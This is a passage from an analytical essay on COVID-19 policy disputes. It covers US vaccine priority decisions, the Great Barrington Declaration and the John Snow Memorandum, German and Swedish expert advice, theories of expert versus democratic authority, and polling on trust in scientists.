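The discussion also weakened one of the original reasons for favouring workers. ACIP's *Summary Report* (2020) records that Peter Szilagyi, a paediatrician on the committee, had supported essential workers partly because so many belonged to minorities. He assumed the same was true of frontline workers and asked for the data. Dooling replied that the racial makeup of frontline workers was closer to that of the whole country, and that minorities were over-represented among the other essential workers, whom the new proposal placed in the later phase. After the vote,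 another member still said that one reason for her support was that minorities were over-represented among frontline workers.

At the meeting, the chair, José Romero, rejected claims that the committee was excluding racial groups. "We have never targeted a specific ethnic or racial group," he said. That was true of the eligibility rules, but he did not mention that race had been a factor in the November scores.

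The committee approved the proposal by 13 votes to 1. The only dissenter, Henry Bernstein, wanted to include people aged 65 to 74 in Phase 1b and said the science supported this because their risks were notably similar to those of people over 75. But *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices’ Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation* (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020) reported quite different death rates, 188 per 100,000 for the younger group and 719 for the older.

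Bernstein's argument about supply was stronger. Officials expected enough doses for 100 million people by the end of February, and adding the group he wanted to include would have brought the first two phases to about 101 million people. Beth Bell, who chaired the work group, answered that these were only projections, and that if they proved too optimistic, people in their eighties would be competing with many more people for appointments. The members could not know in December how many doses would arrive, so they had to decide whether protecting the oldest people from that competition justified making people of 70 wait behind younger frontline workers.

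## The Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum

In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, scientists were arguing about how to protect older people and how much younger people should give up to do it. On 4 October, three professors signed the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to let most people return to normal life. On 14 October, 80 researchers replied with the John Snow Memorandum, named after a Victorian doctor who studied a cholera outbreak in London. It urged governments to keep suppressing the virus.

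### What each group proposed

Harvard biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, and Stanford physician and health economist Jay Bhattacharya wrote the Declaration at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a libertarian think tank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. They wrote that lockdowns were reducing childhood vaccination and cancer screening, worsening heart disease and damaging mental health, and that the working class and the young carried most of the burden. They also noted that the old and infirm were over a thousand times more likely than the young to die of COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Great Barrington Declaration* (2023) reproduces the text.

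The Great Barrington Declaration proposed "focused protection" as an alternative to lockdowns. People at minimal risk of death would live normally and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society protected people at high risk. Schools, restaurants and theatres would open. Care homes would employ staff who had already had the virus and test visitors often. Retired people at home would have groceries delivered and meet relatives outdoors where possible. Once enough people were immune, the virus would stop spreading widely and the vulnerable could go out safely.

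Critics called this a herd immunity strategy. In *Covid-19*, a news report for The BMJ, Lenzer quoted Kulldorff's answer that herd immunity was not a strategy but "a biological reality" that would arrive through infection, vaccination or both. That may be so, but the plan relied on low-risk people getting infected.

Deepti Gurdasani, an epidemiologist at Queen Mary University of London, coordinated the memorandum, which The Lancet published. The university's *Herd immunity in COVID-19 control is a ‘dangerous fallacy’* summarises it. The signatories wanted governments to push infections low enough for testing and contact tracing to catch each local outbreak, so that life could return to near normal without general restrictions. Until then, some restrictions would probably have to continue, with financial and social support for those affected. The signatories admitted that restrictions had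 demoralised the public and reduced trust.

### Questions for evidence

The biggest empirical disagreement was about whether anyone could shield the vulnerable while the virus spread among everyone else. The memorandum said that experience in many countries showed it was impossible to confine an outbreak to one part of society. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, said in an interview that the most vulnerable older Americans often lived with essential workers and had no way to isolate from them. The interview is quoted in *The Atlas Dogma* (2022), a report by Democratic congressional staff on the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. The Declaration said that public health professionals could devise measures for such households, but didn't describe any. Bhattacharya later suggested that the government could house older relatives elsewhere for a limited time,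 and Gupta thought the virus would need about three months to spread through the population.

The size of the task depended on how many people were vulnerable. On the Imperial College team's assumptions, the herd immunity threshold was about 58%. Yvonne Maldonado, an epidemiologist at Stanford, said that 40% of Americans had a raised risk of dying. If they all avoided infection, the immunity would have to come from the other 60%:

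0.58 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.97

Almost everyone outside the vulnerable group would therefore have to catch the virus. If only 20% of people needed shielding, the figure would fall to 0.58 ÷ 0.80, or about 73%. Gupta had argued that the threshold might be lower than others thought, because some people already had some immunity. With a threshold of 30%, infecting half of Maldonado's low-risk group would be enough. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and that immunity lasts.

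The John Snow Memorandum said there was no evidence of lasting protection after infection, and warned of repeated waves over several years. But scientists had known about the virus for only ten months, so nobody could have had evidence of protection lasting for years. The lack of evidence was a good reason not to rely on long-term immunity, but it did not show that immunity would fade. A stronger argument for doubting long-term immunity was that people can catch other coronaviruses more than once.

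The two documents also differed on the danger to young people. The Declaration compared the risk of death at different ages and did not mention long COVID, while the memorandum pointed out that nobody yet understood who might suffer from it. A plan based on risk of death could misclassify people as low-risk if they were likely to survive the virus but stay ill for months.

Some harms of restrictions, such as lost schooling, were easier to document, but the Declaration's supporters also made larger claims. According to Lenzer, Gupta warned of widespread starvation. The charity Oxfam supported this concern in a report, warning that interruptions to food supplies could cause 12,000 deaths a day worldwide, compared with 10,000 a day recorded from COVID-19 in April, though this compares a projection with a count. Oxfam was also concerned with border closures, curfews and travel restrictions, which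 have little to do with local decisions such as whether to open restaurants in Boston. Some of the harm would have continued under focused protection, because fear of the virus, and not only the restrictions, kept people away from hospitals.

All of these harms depended on how long the restrictions would last, and therefore on when a vaccine would arrive. At the time, no company had reported efficacy results from a large vaccine trial. The memorandum's signatories expected vaccines and treatments "within the coming months". Mike Hulme wrote in *COVID-19* that he had co-signed the Declaration partly because he thought a vaccine would come too late to prevent enormous harm to society. The essay *The COVID-19 pandemic* argues that the conflict would have become more important if people had faced another two or three years without a vaccine.

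### Questions that evidence could not settle

Even with a reliable forecast, the groups could have disagreed about liberty. The Declaration would have let people at higher risk decide for themselves whether to join in normal life. Someone who thinks governments should restrict freedom only as a last resort might accept some extra deaths to preserve that choice. Opponents could answer that an infected person endangers others who haven't agreed to the risk, such as a bus driver with a heart condition who can't afford to stay at home.

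The two policies also differ in whose freedom they restrict. Suppression restricts everyone's to some degree. Focused protection restricts the young very little, but vulnerable people who want to avoid the virus have to withdraw from ordinary life while infections are at their highest. The John Snow Memorandum called it "highly unethical" to isolate large parts of the population. The Great Barrington Declaration used equally moral language, calling it "a grave injustice" to keep students out of school.

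Each side also thought the other was putting the risk on the wrong people. The John Snow Memorandum said that focused protection would place an unacceptable burden on health workers, many of whom had already died or suffered trauma. The Great Barrington Declaration objected to the burden of lockdowns on the working class. This was a fair point, since many office staff could work from home during a lockdown while warehouse and grocery staff could not. But opening restaurants would also have exposed waiters and cooks to more infection.

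### Counting lives or years of life

Two people could accept the same estimates and prefer different policies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person who dies of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived another 10 years. Suppose restrictions also cause some deaths, for instance through missed cancer screening, among younger people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years each.

| Invented outcome | Suppression | Focused protection |
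|---|---|---|
| Deaths from COVID-19 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths from missed care and other harms | 400 | 100 |
| **Total deaths** | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| **Total years of life lost** | 26,000 | 24,000 |

Suppression saves 700 lives, but focused protection saves 2,000 years of life. Someone who thinks every death matters equally would choose suppression, while someone who thinks it is worse to die at 40 than at 80 might choose focused protection.

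If everything else in the table stays the same, the choice of measure matters only when focused protection results in between 1,300 and 2,200 COVID-19 deaths. Below that range, focused protection is better on both measures, and above it, suppression is. For example, if shielding failed and 3,000 people died of COVID-19, focused protection would result in 3,100 deaths in total and 34,000 lost years of life, so nobody using either measure would choose it.

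An early vaccine could also remove the conflict. If it ended restrictions so soon that they caused only 100 non-COVID deaths, the same number as under focused protection, the policies would differ only in deaths from COVID-19 and would always rank the same on both measures. People could still disagree about lost schooling, long COVID and the value of freedom, which neither measure includes.

In public, both groups mostly denied that anyone faced such a choice. In a statement reprinted in Catholic Business Journal's *Focused Protection from COVID-19*, the Declaration's authors claimed that lockdowns would, in the long run, cause more deaths from both COVID-19 and other causes. The memorandum's signatories wrote that controlling the virus was the best way to protect "our societies and economies". If either group was right, its policy was better in almost every respect, so it had little need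 to defend its priorities.

### Signatures and appeals to consensus

The Declaration described its authors as "infectious disease epidemiologists and public health scientists". Others could sign online, choosing for themselves whether to sign as scientists, medical practitioners or "concerned citizens". Almost 6,300 scientists and practitioners had signed by 7 October, according to Lenzer, and the website showed about 937,000 signatures across all categories by August 2023. But PolitiFact reported that a British broadcaster had found names such as "Dr. Johnny Bananas" on the list. Bhattacharya said the authors did not have the resources to check every signature.

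The fake names made the totals unreliable, but they did not affect the argument or the support of the prominent co-signers. They included several epidemiologists and Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, along with professors of philosophy, finance and human geography. A professor of finance adds little authority to the claim that care homes can keep out a virus, but a philosopher was at least as well qualified as an epidemiologist to judge whether the young were carrying too much of the burden.

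The memorandum's signatories appealed to consensus instead. They titled their letter in The Lancet "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic: we need to act now", which combines a claim about what scientists believe with a policy recommendation. Dominic Pimenta, a former intensive care doctor who signed it, asked whether the science was really divided and answered, "In short, no." The political setting helps to explain this emphasis, as KFF Health News' *In Letter, Scores Of Scientists Strongly Denounce Herd Immunity* (2020) described the letter as a direct rebuttal to reports that the Trump administration was pushing herd immunity. The memorandum's organisers then collected signatures too, and Becker's Hospital Review put the number at 5,300.

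Agreement among the relevant experts gives a lay person good evidence about whether shielding would work. But neither list showed how much experts agreed, because people who disagreed didn't sign. John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford who opposed long lockdowns, made a similar point in a blog post quoted by BioEdge. He thought that scientists had every right to debate ethical and social questions, but that a petition could not show its signatories were scientifically correct.

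*Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (Ioannidis, 2022) later compared the two groups' citations and online followings. These measures can show only which group was more prominent. Ioannidis argued that the memorandum's supporters had used their greater visibility to make their opponents look like a fringe minority. Critics, including the memorandum signatory Gavin Yamey, replied that the paper contained factual errors and statistical shortcomings.

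### The emails between US health officials

On 5 October, the Declaration's authors met Alex Azar, the US health secretary. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that Scott Atlas, a radiologist who advised President Trump and favoured a similar strategy, had arranged the meeting. Azar tweeted afterwards that the authors had strongly reinforced the administration's approach.

Three days later, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, emailed Fauci and two colleagues. He wrote that the proposal from "the three fringe epidemiologists who met with the Secretary" was getting a lot of attention. "There needs to be a quick and devastating published takedown of its premises," he added, and asked whether one was under way. Fauci replied that night with a Wired article that he said debunked the Declaration,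 according to MRCTV's *Fauci Emails Suggest He and NIH Director Collins Coordinated Attack*. AIER obtained the emails through a freedom of information request.

Congressional investigators asked Collins about his email in a January 2024 interview, and the House Oversight Committee (2024) published the transcript. He said he had been alarmed that a plan he expected to kill tens of thousands of people had reached a cabinet member within a day, without scientific debate. He said he had meant to call the proposal fringe, not its authors, although the email described the epidemiologists that way. He also said he had not told anyone at the NIH to write a rebuttal. In another interview, quoted in Grabien's *Francis Collins Says the Great Barrington Declaration Tried to ‘Short Circuit’*, he regretted some of his wording but did not regret calling the plan dangerous.

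Republican congressional staff drew a harsher conclusion in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Key Takeaways of Dr. Francis Collins Transcribed Interview* (2024), which says that Collins had potentially used his position to try to "quash" the Declaration. His email doesn't support that charge well. He asked for a published rebuttal of the Declaration's premises, which is how scientists normally disagree, and did not ask anyone to remove it or prevent its publication. But he also told The Washington Post that the strategy was "a fringe component of epidemiology". The head of an agency that funds many researchers can discourage them from taking a position by calling it fringe. The political scientists Macedo and Lee have criticised officials' treatment of such dissent.

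Investigators also asked Collins about his July 2023 remark that public health officials attach "infinite value" to stopping a disease and saving a life, and zero value to whether this disrupts people's lives, ruins the economy or keeps children out of school. Collins said he had been describing his own thinking in March or April 2020. He was unapologetic, because he thought his job was to save lives and had counted on other parts of the government to consider the economy and education.

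That is a reasonable division of labour if someone else considers the other harms. But an official who reasons this way can judge only whether focused protection would cause more deaths from COVID-19, not whether the whole plan would be worth it. In October, Collins's stated objection was the number of deaths he expected, which is an empirical claim. Bhattacharya later became director of the NIH himself and still held the post in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NIH Names Dr. John H. Powers III Permanent Director of NIAID* (2026). He was also acting director of the CDC in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026).

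### Values or feasibility?

The dispute over the Declaration concerned practical measures as well as values. Stefan Baral, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Lenzer that he generally agreed lockdowns were causing serious harm, but he had refused to sign the Declaration because it did not set out concrete steps to help the most vulnerable. He thought that governments loosening restrictions also had to remove barriers to healthcare, provide paid leave for people affected by the virus, and offer housing support to those in multigenerational households.

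Baral shared one of the authors' main concerns and still rejected their plan. Other critics could reject it on feasibility alone, without taking a position on whether to count lives or years of life. If they were confident that shielding would fail, they would expect focused protection to do worse on both measures.

The John Snow Memorandum also called isolating large parts of the population unethical, an objection that did not depend on whether isolation could work. The Great Barrington Declaration called for low-risk people to resume normal life "immediately", without waiting for governments to put protections in place. This may have reflected confidence that the protections would follow quickly, or a judgment that a return to normal life was worth the risk that they would not.

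Feasibility also depended on how much governments were willing to spend. Baral pointed out that Sweden had offered paid leave from the beginning, whereas Americans who called in sick might not be able to feed their families. A government could have paid vulnerable workers to stay at home and rented rooms for grandparents who lived with essential workers. These measures would have been expensive and might still have failed, but calling them impossible is partly a judgment about what governments would or should pay for.

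The memorandum's plan had a similar weakness. It required an efficient system for testing people, tracing their contacts and supporting them in isolation, and the signatories admitted that existing systems were ineffective. Each group compared its own policy working well with the other's working badly. The Declaration did not say how many deaths among people the plan had failed to shield would be reason to abandon it, and the memorandum did not say how long restrictions would continue if no vaccine arrived.

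## Expert advice and democratic authority in Germany and Sweden

The scientists who signed the two petitions of October 2020 shared no official role, and a government could ignore them. Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, and Sweden's Public Health Agency were harder to ignore. In December 2020, the Leopoldina called for a hard lockdown. The Swedish agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, had already guided their country through nine months without one. Critics in both countries complained that experts were making decisions that belonged to politicians.

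### The Leopoldina's statement of 8 December

Germany had been in a partial lockdown since 2 November. Infections had stopped growing exponentially but had not fallen. In Leopoldina's *Coronavirus-Pandemie* (2020), a working group of 34 scholars wrote that it was "absolutely necessary from a scientific standpoint" ("aus wissenschaftlicher Sicht unbedingt notwendig") to cut infections quickly and drastically through a hard lockdown. "Unbedingt" literally means "unconditionally", but the English version, Leopoldina's *Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), uses the milder "essential".

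The group proposed that from 14 December pupils would no longer have to attend school and people would work from home wherever possible. From 24 December until at least 10 January, all shops except those selling necessities would close as well.

The group had evidence for part of this. Germans had cut their contacts by about 63% in the spring lockdown but by only 43% in the one then in force, and Ireland and Belgium had brought infections down faster with larger cuts. The group also argued that a stricter lockdown would cost less overall because it would be shorter. It wanted to reduce R to between 0.7 and 0.8.

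Some arithmetic shows why that argument was attractive. Chancellor Angela Merkel's target was 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. On 9 December she reported 20,815 cases in a day, a rate of about 175 per 100,000 in a week, or three and a half times the target. Suppose each infected person infects others about 6.5 days later, as the Imperial College team assumed. With an R of 0.75, the number of rounds of infection, *n*, needed to reach the target is:

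0.75^*n* = 1/3.5, so *n* ≈ 4.4, or about 28 days

With an R of 0.95, it takes 24 rounds, or about five months. But the argument holds only if the lockdown brings R down to the lower value. Germany closed most shops on 16 December, but the weekly rate was still above 50 in mid-February, when the Alpha variant began to push it up again.

Even a reliable forecast would not have made the lockdown necessary "from a scientific standpoint", as the group's own advice on Christmas shows. It wrote that avoiding everyone outside the household would be most effective, but that not seeing close relatives would distress many people, so it allowed small, fixed circles of family or friends. This humane compromise between infections and family life was a value judgment. The group was better equipped than SAGE to discuss such judgments because its members included economists, medical ethicists, a legal philosopher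 and a theologian. It did not explain why it made an exception for Christmas visits but not for bookshops.

### Merkel's speech

The next day, in *Rede von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel zum Haushaltsgesetz 2021*, Merkel (2020) asked parliament to take seriously what science was telling the country, "namely the Leopoldina yesterday". She said she had chosen to study physics in East Germany because a state can suspend many things, but not gravity or the speed of light.

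The comparison fits the finding that more contacts lead to more infections, but not the closure of mulled-wine stalls, which governments were free to allow or forbid. Merkel gave a different kind of reason for closing the stalls. She said that if the result was 590 deaths a day, that was not acceptable "from my point of view". Fauci later presented a similar judgment about daily infections as something "we know for sure". Merkel presented hers as her own, so her opponents could see that they were disagreeing with her judgment.

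She also said she respected the powers of Germany's 16 states, which ran the schools and carried out most health measures. She urged them to reduce contacts among pupils before Christmas, but left it to them whether to lift compulsory attendance, teach online or start the holidays three days early.

### The scholars' protests

Michael Esfeld, a philosopher of science at the University of Lausanne and a member of the Leopoldina, protested inside the academy and then in public. In *Wissenschaft und Aufklärung in der Corona-Krise* (2020), he called the wording a blatant misuse of science by scientists. He argued that no body of knowledge can leave a free society with only one option.

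Esfeld then came close to making the same mistake in arguing against lockdowns. He wrote that in every scenario they would take away many times more years of life than they saved, so the utilitarian verdict on them was devastating. His main source was an economist's estimate based on the historical link between economic growth and life expectancy. That link doesn't show how many years of life are lost in a single recession, and much of the recession would have happened without a lockdown because people were afraid of the virus. His other argument, that the state may not override people's freedom to decide which risks to run, is openly moral and doesn't depend on the estimate.

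Wiesing, Becker and colleagues (2021) at the University of Tübingen made the more careful criticism and took no side on the lockdown. In *Wissenschaftliche (Politik-)Beratung in Zeiten von Corona*, they argued that scientists can recommend a measure only in the form "if you want this, then do that", as in Birch's normatively light advice. A hard lockdown might have been unconditionally necessary as a matter of politics, but scientists could call it necessary only on a condition, which the academy had left out.

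Wiesing and colleagues found the academy's value premise in the preface to its collected statements, where its president called health protection a non-negotiable goal. They objected that the academy had stated this premise only afterwards. This is not quite fair, because the academy had printed a similar principle when it had issued only three statements (Leopoldina, 2020). Their stronger objection is that no society treats health as non-negotiable, or it would ban alcohol and tobacco, and that Germany's constitution puts human dignity first.

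They also asked why Lothar Wieler was one of the authors. He headed the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which answers to the health ministry, so the advice the government received from an independent academy came partly from its own official.

Defenders of the academy pointed to what politicians ask for, which according to Anton (2023), in *Institutionalisierte Beratung unter Zeitdruck*, is often a clear position. A recommendation also attracts more attention than a list of options. The academy often had only 10 to 20 days to produce a statement. Anton mentions a proposal by the philosopher Martin Carrier for combining clear advice with a choice of options. Advisers could write several complete policy packages, each labelled with the values it assumes. In December 2020, one package might have put hospitals first and another schools, and each could still have been specific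 enough to act on.

### Sweden's Public Health Agency

Sweden's constitution forbids ministers to decide how an agency applies the law in an individual case, and by custom they also give agencies considerable freedom in other matters. In 2020, Tegnell became the public face of the country's response. His agency asked people to stay at home if they had symptoms, work from home if they could and avoid unnecessary travel. In late March the government banned gatherings of more than 50 people, but shops, restaurants, gyms and schools for younger pupils stayed open.

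This policy also involved value judgments, and officials made some of them. In March 2020, Tegnell suggested in an email to his Finnish counterpart, Mika Salminen, that keeping schools open might bring herd immunity sooner. Salminen answered that Finnish modellers expected closures to reduce the effect on older people by about 10%. Tegnell asked whether 10% might be worth it. Journalists obtained the emails that summer, and Tegnell denied that herd immunity had been the strategy. His question is ambiguous, but either way, the two officials were discussing how much protection for older people would justify a burden on the young.

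On 14 April, 22 researchers wrote in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the agency had failed and that politicians must step in. They wanted stricter measures and Esfeld wanted looser ones, but they made much the same complaint about who was in charge. The objection to technocracy therefore applies to lenient policies as well as strict ones, because an expert who decides whether a country's restaurants stay open is making a choice about other people's risks either way.

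A lockdown forbids things that a voluntary policy leaves to individual choice. German shopkeepers had to close even if they wanted to open, while Swedes who wanted to be cautious could still stay at home. Someone who thinks coercion needs a special justification will therefore worry more about experts who recommend lockdowns than about experts who advise against them. But not everyone in Sweden could choose their own level of risk. Care home residents in Stockholm, for example, had little control over how much virus their carers brought in.

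The Swedish government appointed a Corona Commission in June 2020, chaired by Mats Melin, a former president of the Supreme Administrative Court. In its first report, the Commission concluded that the general spread of the virus was probably the main reason so many people had died in care homes. In its final report, published in February 2022, it judged Sweden's reliance on voluntary measures fundamentally correct, because people had kept more of their freedom than in many other countries. It also said Sweden should have taken more rigorous and intrusive measures in February and March 2020.

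The Commission criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency. Responsibility for the agency's assessments ultimately rested with its director-general alone, which the Commission thought was a poor way to make decisions in a serious crisis. It said the government should have led the response from the start, despite the agencies' independence. Ministers could have done so, since from April to June 2020 they had temporary powers to close shopping centres and restaurants, which they never used.

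Deferring to the agency also gave ministers someone to blame. In December 2020, as hospitals filled again, Prime Minister Stefan Löfven told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that most of the experts had not foreseen such a wave.

### Why knowing better does not give a right to rule

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways of relating science to politics in an essay of the 1960s, "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion":

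- **Decisionistic.** Politicians choose the goals and experts supply the means. Habermas traced this model to the sociologist Max Weber. He objected that it treats the choice of goals as a sheer act of will, which nobody can argue about rationally.
- **Technocratic.** Experts work out what the situation requires and politicians carry it out. Habermas objected that this disguises questions about how to live as technical problems.
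- **Pragmatistic.** Experts and politicians keep questioning each other, and the public takes part. People revise their goals when they learn what is possible, and their goals affect what scientists investigate.

The phrase "necessary from a scientific standpoint" belongs to the technocratic model. The if-then advice that Wiesing and colleagues recommend is closest to the decisionistic model. It is more honest, but it depends on politicians already knowing what they want, and British ministers often did not. Habermas's third model suits that situation better, although it takes time that a government facing an epidemic may not have.

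The American philosopher David Estlund asks whether better knowledge could entitle anyone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on what people happen to think.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. Their knowledge entitles them to political authority over everyone else.

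Estlund accepts the first two and rejects the third. He calls the move from the second to the third the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This argument goes further than Hume's, because it applies even to an epidemiologist with excellent moral judgment.

His reason is that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will dispute any list of those who know best. If expertise gave a right to rule, Tegnell in Sweden and the Leopoldina in Germany would both have had a claim to that right, and they would have used it in opposite ways.

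### Three replies

Neither country gave experts the power to rule. Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, found that German state governments carried out pandemic policy fairly independently, and that politicians could choose among advisers as expert advice became more varied. On 13 December, Merkel and the state leaders agreed to close most shops from the 16th, eight days before the date the academy had proposed. Hagner (2021), in *Auf die Probe gestellt*, argued that the academy had done what politicians and society had asked of it. He thought citizens should treat its statement as a call to act but not a dictate, and feel free to criticise it.

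This refutes the claim that Germany was a technocracy. It does less to excuse the academy's wording, which would have made a state premier who disagreed with a lockdown seem to be rejecting science. It also doesn't show that the right politicians made the decisions. In *Die Pandemiebekämpfung gehört in die Parlamente!* (2020), Christian Lindner, who led the liberal Free Democrats, complained that heads of government had agreed on restrictions in private and that parliament could only take note of them afterwards. He was objecting to the power of governments, which would have been just as great without scientific advice. The argument is weaker for Sweden, where ministers could have overruled the agency's general approach but mostly adopted it for months.

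A second reply is that emergencies justify handing decisions to people who can act quickly. Estlund supports this with an example in which a flight attendant, after a plane crash, orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger refuses to accept her authority, but Estlund thinks he is under it anyway because it would be wrong to refuse. Her authority comes from the urgent need for someone to direct the rescue, not from knowing best.

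An emergency of that kind lasts for hours, but the Leopoldina issued its statement nine months into the pandemic. Parliaments can also limit the powers they delegate. In November 2020, the German parliament listed the restrictions governments could impose and required governments to publish their reasons and, as a rule, to let each order expire after four weeks. Wiesing and colleagues accept that time pressure may excuse an academy from some of its usual procedures, but they do not think it excuses leaving out the value premise, which would have taken one sentence.

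The third reply is that governments also earn legitimacy through results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls this output legitimacy, as opposed to the input legitimacy that comes from participation and elections. Similarly, Estlund thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to produce better decisions than chance would.

Good results can give an agency authority only if people agree on which results count. In the first half of 2020, Sweden had roughly ten times as many COVID-19 deaths per head as Norway. Over the following two years, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. A Swede who valued open restaurants and one who had lost a parent in April 2020 could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether the agency had earned its authority. For this reason, Rainey, Mormina and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Post-Normal Challenges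 of COVID-19* that a policy's legitimacy depends on whether those affected can see it as good by their own values, as well as on its effectiveness. This standard is hard to meet when a policy divides the public, but governments can at least tell the losing side what was given up and why. Results also arrive too late to give anyone authority when the decision is made.

### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

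The fullest version of the democratic complaint is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, which is mainly about the United States. They argue that governments abandoned their pre-pandemic plans, in which planners had doubted that broad restrictions would work and had warned about the harm they would do. In their account, health officials then concentrated on the virus, and elected leaders failed to weigh the other harms. They also argue that professionals who could work from home suffered little from the restrictions, and that many academics and journalists treated dissent as a moral failing instead of answering it.

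Macedo and Lee's central evidence is a comparison of American states. Before vaccines arrived, states with longer and stricter closures did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates than the others. After vaccines arrived, Republican states had higher death rates, which they link to lower vaccination.

Critics answer that the comparison is unfair to the stricter states. New York and New Jersey lost thousands of people to infections that spread before restrictions began. States also often tightened their rules because they had bad outbreaks, so a simple comparison can make a useful measure look ineffective.

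In *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths* (2024), the economist Christopher Ruhm adjusted for other differences between states and estimated that the United States would have had 10% to 21% fewer excess deaths between July 2020 and June 2022 if every state had matched the ten strictest. This is good evidence against the view that restrictions achieved nothing. But Ruhm linked the benefit to mask and vaccine requirements, and found that limits on activities mostly made no clear difference. His results on closures are closer to Macedo and Lee's view than to that of their critics.

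Official rules also differ from what people do. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare businesses on either side of local boundaries in spring 2020. Consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and they attributed only 7 of those to legal restrictions. This helps explain why strict and lenient states had similar results. It also weakens the charge that lockdown orders wrecked the economy, because most of the drop in traffic came from customers who stayed away by choice. School closures are different, since parents could not send their children to a closed school.

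The book's argument depends on the old plans being more one-sided than they were. The World Health Organization's 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza called the evidence for most such measures weak, but still allowed for school closures in a severe pandemic. Planners' doubts about whether a measure would work did not show that trying it was wrong, especially once hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing.

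The critics' answers leave the complaint about debate largely intact. Even if every restriction had saved lives, officials would still have owed the public an explanation of what they were giving up in exchange. But the governors complicate Macedo and Lee's account of experts displacing politics, because they issued most of the American orders and later had to face the voters. In November 2022, Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, who had imposed strict rules, and Ron DeSantis of Florida, who had lifted his early, both won re-election comfortably. German and Swedish voters had no chance to judge the leaders who had relied on the Leopoldina and on Tegnell's agency, because Merkel did not stand again in 2021 and Löfven resigned that November.

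## What happens to public trust when scientists recommend policies

German and Swedish voters could not remove the scientists who advised their governments, but they could stop believing them. Many critics of "follow the science" predict that people will do this when officials present a policy as if research had settled it. In Your Local Epidemiologist's *Science, Policy, and Values*, Kristen Panthagani, a doctor who writes about health communication, argues that American public health officials wrongly treated vaccine mandates as the scientifically correct choice, and that people who resented the threat to their jobs then looked for reasons to doubt the vaccines.

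The economist Tim Brennan describes the mechanism in *To End Science Denial, Admit That Policymaking Is Not All Science* (The Regulatory Review). In his account, someone who dislikes a policy and hears that science dictates it must either accept the policy or deny the science. But they could also accept the science and deny that the policy follows from it. Whether people overlook that option is an empirical question.

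### How confidence in scientists has changed

The polling organisation Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in October 2025. The figure was 87% in April 2020 and had fallen to 77% by December 2021. About half of the 5,111 adults in the 2025 survey rated scientists, and the others rated medical scientists, with almost the same result.

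The full figures in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) make the fall harder to blame on how officials talked about science. Confidence in scientists had risen from 76% in 2016 to 86% in January 2019, so the fall returned it to roughly its 2016 level. Americans also lost confidence in most other groups during the pandemic. The table shows the percentage of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in each group.

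| Group | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 87 | 77 | 77 |
| The military | 83 | 74 | 76 |
| Police officers | 78 | 69 | 70 |
| School principals | 83 | 65 | 70 |
| Business leaders | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| Elected officials | 36 | 24 | 28 |

Confidence in the military fell almost as far as confidence in scientists, even though nobody appealed to trust in the military to justify lockdowns. Some of the fall in confidence in scientists therefore probably reflects a general loss of confidence in institutions.

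That cannot be the whole explanation, because confidence fell mostly among Republicans. The share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021 and was 65% in 2025, compared with 90% of Democrats. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence did fall, from 55% in November 2020 to 44% in 2025, but it had been 43% in early 2019.

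*How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites research showing that trust also fell in France and Italy. But *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) found that it stayed high in Finland through five surveys between April 2020 and March 2022. Supporters of the right-wing Finns Party, however, were less likely to trust the national health institute.

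The broadest evidence comes from *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. It measured trust with 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, concern for others and openness. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People were more confident in scientists' competence than in their honesty or openness: 78% thought scientists were qualified, 57% thought most were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views.

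Cologna and colleagues surveyed each country only once, so they cannot show whether trust had fallen. An average can also hide intense hostility from a minority, such as the abuse that led to police protection for Chris Whitty. In most countries, the researchers found no clear link between people's politics and their trust in scientists, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. They suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology, which is another possible explanation for the American party gap.

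### Whether people want scientists involved in policy

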